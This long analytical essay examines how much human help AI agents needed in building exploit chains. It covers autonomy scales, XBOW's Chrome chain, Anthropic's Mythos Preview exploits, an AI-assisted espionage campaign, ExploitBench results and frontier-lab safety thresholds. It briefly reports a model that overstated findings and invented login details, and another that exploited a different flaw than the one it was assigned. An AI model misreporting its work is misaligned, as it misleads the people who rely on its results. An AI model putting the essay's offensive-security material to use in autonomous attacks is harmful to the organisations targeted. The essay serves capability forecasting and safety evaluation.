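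SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026) is the latest edition of the car industry's six-level scale, numbered 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver must supervise continually. A Level 3 system drives under defined conditions, but a human has to take over after an alert. A Level 4 system also drives only under defined conditions, but nobody has to take over. Level 5 removes the restriction to defined conditions.

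SAE International assigns a level to the driving feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the human, so a driver who ignores the road while using cruise control still counts as the driver.

The standard discourages any use of the word "autonomous". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that even a highly independent vehicle relies on communication and cooperation with others. An AI agent that depends on a scaffold and a test machine is not fully independent either.

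Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role of the user:

- L1, operator: the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- L2, collaborator: the user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads, and the user gives feedback and preferences.
- L4, approver: the user responds only when the agent gets stuck or wants to do something consequential.
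- L5, observer: the user can watch the agent or switch it off, but can't steer it.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these levels.

The "user" in this scale can be another AI agent. An exploit-writing agent that consults an AI supervisor would be at L3 even if no person took part, so a forecast about human involvement should count only human users.

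### Mayoral-Vilches on automation and autonomy

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) argues that security companies confuse automation with autonomy. An automated system carries out predefined tasks, like a factory robot repeating the same weld. An autonomous system adapts to situations its designers didn't foresee. A conventional web scanner is automated because it flags anything that matches a known pattern. An AI agent can instead decide which parts of a site look promising and write a new exploit for what it finds.

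One researcher adapts the SAE scale for driving automation to security work. Level 0 means using no tools at all, which he considers practically impossible. At Level 1, people use conventional hacking tools and make every decision. A Level 2 system suggests plans or code for a human to carry out. A Level 3 system completes whole attacks in well-defined situations but needs people to handle unusual cases, check results and decide on fixes. A Level 4 system carries out the full security assessment, including suggesting fixes, with minimal human involvement. A Level 5 system would perform every security task under all conditions without people. He wrote in 2025 that no Level 5 system existed and that one might never exist.

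This scale measures the range of a system's work as well as its independence. An agent that built full Chrome chains with no human help but never suggested a fix might stay at Level 3. The comparison with cars also fails at Level 2, where the car steers and brakes under supervision but the security model only gives advice.

Mayoral-Vilches's main example of a mislabelled product is an AI system from XBOW that reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward people for reporting bugs. XBOW wrote that the system was "fully autonomous" and "requires no human input", but also that its security team had reviewed the reports before submitting them, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches adds that people designed the prompts, built the tools and shaped the system's decisions, and he calls it "a powerful assistant, not an autonomous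 hacker".

He is right about the advertising. People filtered the reports, so we can't tell from the leaderboard position how many false alarms the system would have submitted on its own. But he also argues that a human who can veto the output is part of the system, even if the review happens later. This rule is too strict for judging what a model can do. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic has human experts check its most severe findings before reporting them to software makers. The rule would probably disqualify the FreeBSD exploit, although that check could not have helped Mythos Preview write it. Responsible researchers usually make such checks, so almost no lawful result would qualify.

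Mayoral-Vilches also uses two tests, whether a system adapts and whether people are involved, which can give different results. He says AI agents adapt to what they find, so they have at least some autonomy by his definition, but his case against XBOW rests mainly on the presence of people. A traditional scanner, by contrast, can run unattended all night without adapting to anything. Forecasters need to ask both whether the model chose the steps and whether people intervened.

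He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his employer, Alias Robotics, makes CAI, an open-source rival to XBOW's system. He places CAI at around Level 4 and describes it as semi-autonomous in practice. Later that year, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) gave "CAI autonomous system" as an example of AI that works independently while humans only oversee it.

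### The survey of 47 offensive systems

Mayoral-Vilches found no fully autonomous security system in 2025, but Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, put most offensive systems at Level 3, the top of their own scale. They reviewed 274 papers and graded 47 offensive systems, with 39 at Level 3, five at Level 2 and three at Level 1. Only five of the 35 defensive systems they graded were at Level 3.

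The scale has four levels. A Level 0 system only makes recommendations, and a Level 1 system is a copilot that assists a human. A Level 2 system does parts of the work independently but needs approval at critical points. A Level 3 system plans, reasons and acts from start to finish "with minimal or no human intervention".

Because of the words "minimal or no", Level 3 includes both systems that occasionally need a person's help and systems that never do. The survey therefore doesn't show that 39 systems could operate unassisted. Shahriar and colleagues also grade the authority that designers gave each system rather than what people did in a particular run.

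The result is even weaker evidence about exploit chains. Many of the offensive systems are for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises attempts to break into its network. That work often involves scanning for known weaknesses, without any need for a sandbox escape. Researchers can also let an offensive agent act without approval in an isolated test network, whereas a defensive agent that disconnects the wrong computer can disrupt a business, so its designers have good reason to require approval. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the gap partly to this difference in acceptable risk.

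VulnBot is at Level 3 on both Shahriar and colleagues' scale and Mayoral-Vilches's. Level 3 is the highest level of autonomy on the first scale, but on the second, people still have to handle unusual cases and check the findings at that level. Mayoral-Vilches puts another system, PentestGPT, at Level 2, where humans carry out every action, while Shahriar and colleagues cite it as an example of the move towards fully autonomous execution.

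The table gives an approximate match between the four degrees and the published scales.

| Degree | SAE International | Feng and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches | Shahriar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Outside the scale | L1 | Level 2 | Level 0 |
| Co-piloting | Level 1 | L2 | Between Levels 2 and 3 | Level 1 |
| Supervised agent | Levels 2 and 3 | L3 and L4 | Levels 3 and 4 | Level 2 and part of Level 3 |
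| Unassisted operation | Levels 4 and 5 | L5 | Level 5 | The rest of Level 3 |

Product names don't establish how autonomous a system is either. Feng and colleagues think "copilot" suits L1, their lowest level, which is closer to suggestion than to co-piloting. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks "independently", whereas Anthropic's definition requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A headline about an "AI agent" that wrote an exploit may therefore suggest more independence than the work involved.

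### Approvals, encouragement and restarts

Some agents fall between supervised and unassisted operation, such as one whose operator approves every step without reading it. This agent can't proceed without the approvals, so it is supervised by design, and Mayoral-Vilches would put it at Level 3 at most. But the approvals contain no information, and a program that always clicked "yes" would presumably have led to the same exploit.

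Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a dangerous task is about as dangerous as one that needs no approval. People forecasting capability can reasonably count this run as evidence that the agent could have worked unassisted, unless the person refuses even one step for a good reason, because the agent then benefits from human judgement. Outsiders will rarely know whether the person read the requests, so a tester who wants to settle the question should let a program approve them.

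A person who says only "keep going" gives a little help, because the message signals to an agent that was about to give up that someone thinks it should continue. If an expert sends it after noticing that the agent is close to success, it also conveys a useful judgement. The agent is then supervised, though it received very little help. If the scaffold sends the same message automatically, no human has intervened, so the ExploitBench runs with automatic reminders can still count as unassisted.

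Restarting failed runs doesn't help the agent within any single run. If a tester decides in advance to make 20 attempts and a program checks the results, each attempt can be unassisted. But if the tester reads the first failure and rewrites the instructions for the next attempt, the agent benefits from what the tester learned. The series is then closer to supervised operation, even if the tester never interrupts a run.

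The number of attempts also matters. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found lets an attacker crash machines remotely and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found it cost under $50, but they acknowledge that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

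For the 100 known Linux flaws, Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview separately for the shortlist and for each exploit. They say the model wrote the exploits without human intervention after an initial prompt, which can be true of each exploit even though the whole project took more than one request. The separate requests would matter only if a person had used their own judgement between them, for example by removing flaws that looked too hard.

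Anthropic's account of overnight requests is easier to classify. Engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities that would let an attacker run code remotely, and the next morning they had a complete, working exploit. They couldn't approve or redirect anything while they slept, so this was unassisted operation unless somebody else stepped in. Their lack of training also makes it unlikely that their requests contained expert hints.

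Carlini and colleagues give this account in a single sentence and don't name the targets, describe the scaffold or say how many engineers got no working exploit. It is therefore evidence that the model could do this at least once, but not that it could do so reliably or against well-protected software. The FreeBSD exploit is better documented. Carlini and colleagues call it "fully autonomous" and explain that no human took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the initial request, which closely matches the definition of unassisted operation.

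### When the stages differ

A single label can misdescribe a project in which people did much more at some stages than at others. Carlini and colleagues, for example, say Mythos Preview acted fully autonomously when it found and combined ways to read and write memory in several browsers. The researchers then "worked with" the model to make the results more severe. In one case, the finished exploit let one website read data from another. In another, they combined the model's exploit with a sandbox escape and an operating system exploit, so that a visit to a web page gave the attacker write access to the kernel.

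Neither "autonomous" nor "co-piloted" describes the whole of that last attack, because the model did the early stages alone and humans contributed to the later ones. "Worked with" is also vague, since it could mean days of joint research or one further request. Elsewhere in the same post, Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview autonomously wrote an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox. They may be referring to a different exploit, but they withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed, so readers can't check.

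Labeling each stage separately avoids much of this confusion, just as SAE International grades the driving feature in use rather than the whole car. Human factors researchers have also moved beyond a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* notes that Parasuraman and colleagues refined Sheridan and Verplank's levels into a model with both types and levels of interaction.

Suppose the model finds all of Alder's flaws and writes the script engine exploit unassisted, a researcher co-pilots the crossing of the inner boundary, and the model crosses the outer boundary under supervision. Labeling each stage separately shows where the model still needed help. If a forecast needs one label for the whole chain, that label should be co-piloting, because the co-piloted stage involved the most human control. For a forecast of whether AI can build the chain without people, unassisted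 work on the other stages isn't enough.

Labels for separate stages can still leave out important work. Someone has to decide which flaws fit together and when to abandon a plan, as XBOW's researchers did for their Chrome chain. Labels that cover only the individual exploits leave out those decisions, so joining the exploits should have its own label.

### Running alone and failing

The degree of human involvement doesn't show how capable a model is. A weak model can run overnight without help and may produce nothing. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 had a success rate near zero at autonomous exploit development, where it worked with as little human help as a successful model would have.

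In their survey, Shahriar and colleagues rate HPTSA, a team of AI agents that attacks websites, as Level 3, the highest level of autonomy on their scale. But HPTSA exploited only 42% of the flaws in a set of web zero-days, even with five attempts at each.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Shahriar and colleagues note that the same model could power both a Level 1 copilot and a Level 3 agent. If XBOW's researchers chose to direct a model closely, that doesn't prove the model would have failed without them.

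Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user starts approving or rejecting its actions, then gives feedback and preferences, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches that rate. The agent's level is the one at which it first succeeds. Such a test might have shown that Opus 4.6 needed guidance on the FreeBSD flaw and Mythos Preview didn't.

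The result would depend partly on the human, because a hint from an experienced exploit writer helps more than one from a beginner. Every round should also allow the same number of new attempts on fresh copies of the target. Otherwise, an agent that fails alone and later succeeds with help may have succeeded only because it got another try.

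## Measuring what the humans contributed

Two runs can get the same label even though people helped much more with one than the other. One researcher supervising an agent might restart a frozen test machine, while another might supply the idea that makes the exploit possible. The label also covers only the run itself, and people do a lot of work before and after it.

Before a run, people choose the target, build the scaffold, write the instructions and set up a copy of the target for the agent to attack. During the run, they may redirect the agent, reject false results and decide which stages to join. Afterwards, they check the agent's output, fix what doesn't work and decide whether to use the result.

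A run counts as unassisted if no one helps during it, so a company could spend a year building a scaffold and still call the result unassisted. That isn't necessarily misleading, because the company can reuse the scaffold on its next target, whereas a correction 30 hours into a run helps only that run. But an attacker without the scaffold may be unable to repeat the result.

Lair (2026) argues in *From AI Agents to RCE* that the advantage comes from the system around the model rather than the model itself. Lair's team at the security company Quarkslab built a workflow that guides agents through separate stages, from exploring a program's code to exploiting it. In FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely, the workflow found flaws that an attacker could combine to run code. A researcher also guided the process and validated the findings, so it is unclear how much of the success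 came from the workflow and how much from the researcher's help.

Press reports often describe only the middle period, the run itself. In April, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reported that Mythos Preview can "autonomously identify zero-day vulnerabilities" and build exploits for them. That fits what happened during runs such as the FreeBSD one, but people had set up the workspace and written the prompt beforehand, and human experts checked the most severe findings afterwards.

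### XBOW's six days in August

XBOW built its Chrome chain in six days, from Sunday 2 August to Friday 7 August, but the preparation took much longer. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the company set itself the challenge at a staff meeting in January and that its first full Chrome chain had taken two months. XBOW therefore began the six-day effort with experience of the same job, and presumably with tools and notes from the first attempt.

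One researcher, Dolan-Gavitt, built the August chain with agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. XBOW divided the work into five parallel campaigns rather than asking a single agent for a complete exploit. The campaigns were a broad search for vulnerabilities, memory corruption in V8, an escape from V8's walled-off memory, an escape from the process sandbox, and joining the parts. This division was a substantial contribution because it gave the agents a plan that matched Chrome's defences.

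The finished chain used three flaws, one each in V8, the code that decodes animated images, and Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the sandbox. Together, they let a web page run code on a Windows computer. Google confirmed and fixed all three and paid XBOW $250,000, its top reward for a full chain.

One version of the chain nearly failed because it relied on a flaw Google already knew about. XBOW had a backup ready and swapped it in. An agent testing the exploit on its own copy of Chrome might not have noticed the problem, since the flaw would still have worked there.

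Dolan-Gavitt puts the model charges for the six days at roughly $40,000, based on stored usage logs. That figure leaves out the researcher's time and the months before August.

The agents did the searching and building, and XBOW's researchers directed them. The table assigns each part of the work to one of the four degrees, as well as XBOW's description allows.

| Part of the work | What people did | Likely degree |
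|---|---|---|
| Searching for flaws | Chose targets, supplied context and redirected searches | Supervised agent |
| Exploiting the flaw in V8 | Challenged the agents' results | Supervised agent or co-piloting |
| Escaping V8's walled-off memory | Challenged the agents' results | Supervised agent or co-piloting |
| Escaping the process sandbox | Challenged the agents' results | Supervised agent or co-piloting |
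| Joining the stages | Decided which parts to use | Co-piloting |

The three exploit stages have the same entry because XBOW describes the division of labour for the project as a whole. People may have done far more on one stage than on another. The right label for the whole chain is co-piloting, because people decided how the parts would fit together.

Some of the wording could also cover a lot of human help. "Chose targets" might mean that someone picked Chrome, and the agents could still have worked unassisted after that. It might also mean that someone told the agents to examine the image decoder, which would have given them a large part of the answer. Dolan-Gavitt writes that the agents "developed exploit stages", while The Hacker News describes their work as first drafts. If they were only drafts, a person or another agent had to finish them, and neither account makes clear which.

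The Hacker News calls XBOW's chain "AI-assisted" and, in its headline, credits researchers with building the exploit. Two weeks later, in a headline about Anthropic's October chains, it credited the AI model with joining the flaws. AI may have done much more of the work at Anthropic than at XBOW, as the headlines suggest, but XBOW's AI also looks less independent because the company disclosed more about what its people did.

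### Four measures

The simplest measure is the percentage of recorded steps that the agent carried out. Scaffolds log every command, so a company can calculate this figure without asking anyone what they did. But the result depends heavily on what the scaffold counts as one step.

Human hours are better for estimating how many people have the resources to build an exploit. XBOW estimates that a team of four without language models would need six to nine months, or about 500 to 760 working days in total. That is roughly 80 to 130 times the six days that one researcher worked. XBOW hasn't published how many people worked on the first chain, which took two months. If we add that time, the ratio falls to between 10 and 16 assuming one person worked on it full time, or to three or four assuming four people did.

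The smallest of these figures is the best guide to what a newcomer would need, and the largest is the best guide to what XBOW's next chain might require. None of them shows whether the hours required an expert, because an hour of a top exploit writer's work counts the same as an hour of clicking "approve".

Another option is to count human decisions, meaning choices that changed what the agent did next, and leave out typing and routine approvals. However, someone has to judge which choices count, and a simple total gives choosing a file name the same weight as choosing which boundary to attack.

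The most informative way to measure the human contribution is to repeat the work without the person and check whether the agent still succeeds. This comes closest to answering what most forecasters want to know, which is whether AI could have built the exploit without people. It is also the most expensive measure, because the extra runs cost money.

### An invented log of 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent builds a full chain against Alder, the invented browser, and the log contains 1,000 actions, 990 by the agent and ten by a researcher. The researcher approved six commands, restarted a frozen test machine twice and rejected one false result. The researcher's other action, number 430 in the log, was a message telling the agent to stop examining the script engine and look at how Alder prints pages. The agent soon found the flaw it needed in the printing code and finished the chain.

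The agent spent hundreds of actions in the wrong part of the browser before a person told it where to look, yet the company could truthfully announce that the work was 99% autonomous.

The other measures give different results. The researcher may have read the agent's notes for five hours before writing that message, but the log doesn't record reading. If the six approvals were automatic, the researcher made only two decisions that affected the work, rejecting the false result and redirecting the search.

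A tester could measure how much the message mattered by restoring everything to the moment before action 430, then starting 20 fresh copies of the agent with the message and 20 without it. If 15 succeed with the message and only one without it, the agent needed the idea. But if 14 succeed without it, the agent would probably have found the printing code anyway. The original log would be the same in both cases, so the tester couldn't tell them apart by counting the actions in it.

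The 99% can also change without any change in the agent's ability. If the scaffold had grouped the agent's commands in tens, its 990 actions would have become 99, and its share would have dropped to 91%. If the agent had wasted another 9,000 actions before the message, its share would have risen to 99.9%, making it look more autonomous even though it was less efficient.

Lair makes a similar point about human researchers. They spend most of the day reading code, but Lair thinks the real work is "the moment of suspicion", when the researcher notices that something looks wrong. A count of actions gives nearly all the weight to the reading.

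The initial suspicion of a flaw can also come from the agent, and a modest share of the actions could then understate its contribution. XBOW doesn't say in its account whether a person or an agent first suspected the image decoder.

### The claim of 80–90%

The best-known percentage of this kind comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said that attackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. SC Media says the attackers were suspected of being sponsored by China and puts the number of targets at about 30. According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points.

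These two figures are compatible because they measure different things. An AI system can do 90% of the work while people make every decision that determines whether the campaign goes ahead. Neither figure shows whether the campaign could have continued without those people, which depends on what they decided and whether the model would have chosen equally well.

Some security researchers doubted the claim because Anthropic had published too little technical detail for outsiders to check it. Others pointed out that hackers automated much of this work long before language models. That objection would apply even if Anthropic published everything. A simple program that tries 10,000 stolen passwords performs almost all the actions in that part of an attack, but nobody would call it an autonomous hacker. The share of the actions an AI system performs is therefore informative only when compared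 with the share ordinary tools would have performed on the same job.

Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had overstated some findings and sometimes invented login details. Someone had to catch those errors, which takes few recorded actions even when it takes a lot of time.

The campaign was also an intrusion into organisations, which an attacker can carry out with existing exploits. So even if the 80–90% figure is right, it is weak evidence about how much of a new exploit chain AI could build.

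### Human help in Anthropic's October chains

Anthropic gives no percentage for its October chains, only the phrases "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", which The Hacker News quoted. The first suggests unassisted operation. The second is weaker, since it would also be true if a researcher had redirected the model once at a crucial moment. The chains therefore fall somewhere between a supervised agent and unassisted operation, and the amount of human help may have varied among the five.

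Anthropic's announcement also says that the attacks worked with "little to no user interaction", which is easy to misread. The user here is the victim, who at most has to open a web page. An attack that needs nothing from its victim may still have taken people months to develop.

Anthropic used the model for "the past few months" and chose five chains to describe. If people picked promising flaws from a larger set of results and asked the model to pursue them, they contributed judgement between runs, even if they never interrupted a run.

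Official credits are also poor evidence of how people and models divided the work, because they show who gets recognition for a report. According to The Hacker News, Google's release notes credit some of the Chrome fixes to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude". In that wording, the person did the work and the model helped, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's description. Google credits Dolan-Gavitt for two of XBOW's flaws, and the public record of the Windows flaw names no finder.

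The table sets out what the companies have disclosed about all three cases.

| Measure | XBOW's Chrome chain | Anthropic's October chains | The 2025 espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions by AI | Unknown | Unknown | 80–90% |
| Human hours | One researcher for six days, after months of earlier work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human decisions | Kinds of decision listed, but no count | Unknown | Perhaps four to six |
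| What fails without the human | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What a removal test could look like

ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing on 41 known V8 flaws, includes a comparison similar to a removal test. Lee and Brumley ran the nine models once with a plain scaffold and again with automatic reminders. They also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex. No human coached a model in any of these runs.

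The scaffold sent the reminders in three situations. After 50 turns without a submission, it prompted the agent to submit whatever it had. When three-quarters of the turns were gone, it gave the agent the number remaining and prompted it to focus on the best result still within reach. If the agent stopped early, the scaffold prompted it to continue.

The table shows how many of the 41 bugs three of the models took to each stage, counting the best of three runs.

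| Model and setup | Triggered the bug | Engine-level primitive | General-purpose primitive | Code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, reminders | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reminders | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, plain | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
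| Claude Mythos Preview, reminders | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

With reminders, GPT-5.5 built engine-level primitives on nine more bugs, although the reminders contained no information about V8 or the bugs. An agent gets credit only for what it submits, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.5 submitting partial results that it would otherwise not have submitted. Its results higher up the scale were slightly worse with reminders.

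The same reminders appear to have hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro's results badly, but its runs also had about three times as many failed connections to the model, which ended runs early. The number of bugs on which it reached the faulty code fell from 40 to 29. Reaching that code mostly requires reading the fix, and it's hard to see how an occasional reminder would make a model worse at reading. The failed connections probably explain much of the drop, so the result is weak evidence that coaching harms Gemini.

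In this test, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. With Codex, GPT-5.5 gained almost as many engine-level primitives as it did with the reminders, at about a fifth of the cost of the plain scaffold. It also ran its own code on one bug, while Mythos Preview did so on 18 with the plain scaffold.

Lee and Brumley leave the reminders out of their main score because a model's response to them depends partly on how well it follows instructions. There is good reason to measure human help separately too, since some agents will make better use of an expert's hint than others.

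A removal test for human help could compare three groups of runs, all starting from a copy of the work as it stood just before a person stepped in. One group would get no message, another would get an automatic "please continue", and the last would get the person's actual message. If the last two groups did equally well, a timer could have replaced the person. If only the actual message helped, the person had supplied knowledge or judgement that the agent lacked.

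In runs without the person, a program would have to grant routine approvals, or every run would fail simply because those approvals were missing. Removing one hint at a time can mislead testers. If two hints each pointed to the right part of the browser, the agent could do without one of them but perhaps not without both. The tests should therefore include runs with no help at all.

Testers should also use the original model, because a newer one may have read a published description of the exploit. XBOW would need GPT-5.6 Sol and the August version of Chrome. Repeating the whole campaign ten times without researchers would cost about $400,000 in model charges if each run cost as much as the original. Replaying only the moments when someone intervened would be cheaper, but is possible only if XBOW saved the state of the work at each one.

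### Checking, repairing and using the results

After a run, people are often the slowest part of the process. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of scanning, of which the company had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand.

A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives later figures, for the year up to 2 November:

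| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Of the reported findings, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside firms checking them. The October and November counts may not cover exactly the same period, but candidates seem to be arriving much faster than people can review them.

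The reviewers rejected 367 of the findings they examined, or about 6%. If the unreviewed findings are of similar quality, most of them are real vulnerabilities. Their quality may differ, though, because Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings. The confirmed total also includes flaws that someone had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

The low rejection rate suggests that the models could find most of these flaws without the reviewers. The reviewers mainly save maintainers from false alarms, judge how serious each flaw is and write usable reports. So even if humans reviewed every finding, the system may have hardly needed them to find the flaws.

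Anthropic now lets open-source projects skip this review by opting in to a service, described in *OSS Scanner*, that sends maintainers reports as soon as a scan finishes. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) writes about signing up radare2, a program for analysing other software. Two weeks later, pancake received 372 reports in one email and found no false positives among them. Removing the reviewers did little harm to the quality of this batch, though it's only one project.

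The remaining work fell to pancake, who maintains radare2 mostly alone, as a hobby. The project's policy is to fix and publish any known vulnerability within 24 hours. Fixing flaws is also a burden for larger projects. By pancake's account, more than 100 developers took about two months to fix 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox.

An attacker can skip nearly all of this work, because a maintainer has to deal with every real flaw, while an attacker can pick a few promising ones and ignore the other 30,000. A working exploit is also easier to check than a bug report, because the attacker can run it against a private copy of the target and see whether the calculator opens. The backlog therefore shows how much work defenders face, but it is a poor guide to how many people an attacker would need. Someone would still have to choose the victims and decide to launch the attack, unless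 the agent made those choices too.

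## How safety frameworks define the capability

AI companies also have to decide whether choosing a target counts as human involvement, because their safety frameworks depend on it. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do once a model has them. Forecasters often borrow wording from these frameworks for their questions.

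OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. Once a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level. Before releasing a model at that level, Google must make a documented case that the model is safe enough.

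### The thresholds

A High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for them "without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given "only a high level desired goal".

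Google DeepMind's level applies to a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift here means the extra help an attacker gets compared with working without generative AI.

| | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical, exploit condition | OpenAI: Critical, attack condition | Google DeepMind: cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
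| End point | Automated attacks, or automated discovery and exploitation of flaws | "Functional" zero-day exploits | A complete attack using a new strategy | Severe additional harm |
| Target | "Reasonably hardened" for attacks, unstated for exploits | "Hardened real-world critical systems" | "Hardened targets" | Unstated |
| Reliability | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated, but affects expected harm |
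| Number of targets | Unstated | "Many" | Unstated | Unstated |
| Human involvement | "Automating", to an unstated degree | None, but OpenAI doesn't define "intervention" | A person sets the goal | A person may direct the attack |

None of these thresholds mentions an exploit chain. A zero-day exploit for the script engine in Alder, the invented browser, would be functional even if the attacker stayed confined to the page's process. A model could therefore meet the exploit condition, as written, without building a full chain.

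OpenAI doesn't say how often a functional exploit has to work, or how many failed runs an agent may have before producing one. It also doesn't say how many systems are "many" or which systems are "critical". In explaining the risk, it mentions attacks on military and industrial systems and on its own infrastructure. A popular browser is not obviously in the same category, though an attacker could exploit one to get into organisations that run such systems.

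### Scaffolds and human intervention

OpenAI evidently allows a model to use tools and scaffolds built by people, although "without human intervention", read literally, could rule them out. Its 2025 wording of the exploit condition begins with "a tool-augmented model", and the company says it tests models with the best scaffolds available.

OpenAI left out "tool-augmented" when it restated the condition in August and September 2026. But it also said GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical because, "with the right tools and access", the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

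That explanation is less strict than the framework. If a person guided one step in ten, the work would meet the explanation's standard, because nobody guided each step, but not the framework's, because a human intervened. XBOW's agents worked for long stretches between the researchers' decisions, so its Chrome chain arguably meets the looser standard, but it doesn't meet the framework's.

In December 2025, OpenAI described High differently than in its framework, as covering models that can build "working zero-day remote exploits" for well-protected targets or "meaningfully assist" with sophisticated intrusions that are hard to detect. The first part is stricter than the framework, which doesn't require High models to find zero-days or attack remotely. The second is looser, because a model can assist with an attack without automating it. A forecaster who uses the term "High" should say which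 description applies.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High and announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to meet the Critical threshold.

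"Treated as", "cannot rule out" and "meets" express different degrees of confidence. OpenAI had said in December that it would plan as though each new model could reach High, so treating a model as High may be a precaution rather than a finding that it has reached that level. Someone forecasting when a model will reach Critical needs to say whether a statement like the one from August would count as reaching it.

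The public benchmarks could not show whether Astra met the exploit condition, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym use known flaws and the condition requires zero-days. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI found that Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then ran its own code by exploiting a different published flaw from memory. This takes skill, but it doesn't show that Astra can find new flaws.

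The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's own experts supervised Astra's work on real products. They could step in for safety and check results, but were not allowed to give Astra specialist knowledge or ideas, or to influence the direction of its research. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary AI-assisted research, in which a person points the agent at a familiar part of the product and steers it away from dead ends.

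Models had already been getting better at recovering from failed approaches without help. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes tests, conducted with the security company Pattern Labs, that ranged from self-contained hacking puzzles to simulated networks. Claude Opus 4 was markedly better at changing its approach when one failed.

Astra worked in OpenAI's Codex with web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. People chose the products, set the goal and supplied the source code and tools. OpenAI evidently doesn't count any of this as human intervention, which fits the definition of unassisted operation.

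Besides the browser chain, Astra built an operating system exploit within 12 hours that took an attacker from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the machine. OpenAI's two accounts seem to differ on how the exploit worked. The 1 September announcement describes several flaws combined into a chain, while the system card, published two days later, describes an exploit that used one of the flaws Astra had found. They may refer to different exploits. Either would support the Critical designation, but only the one combining several flaws would clearly count in a forecast about chains.

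The judgement depended on three terms in the exploit condition:

- **"Hardened".** If OpenAI had stopped at Astra's first browser chain, which didn't face all of the public version's protections, the result would have been open to challenge. The adapted chain is much stronger evidence. The word is still loose, since OpenAI also calls the stand-alone script engine in ExploitBench "hardened". Besides seeing no success against "fully hardened targets", Irregular found that Astra solved none of the seven challenges in its Elite category.

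- **"Without human intervention".** When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to adapt the browser chain, they changed what it had to attack without telling it how, so the request was compatible with OpenAI's rule against expert help. A strict reader could still count it as an intervention, though that reader would have no such objection to the operating system exploit.

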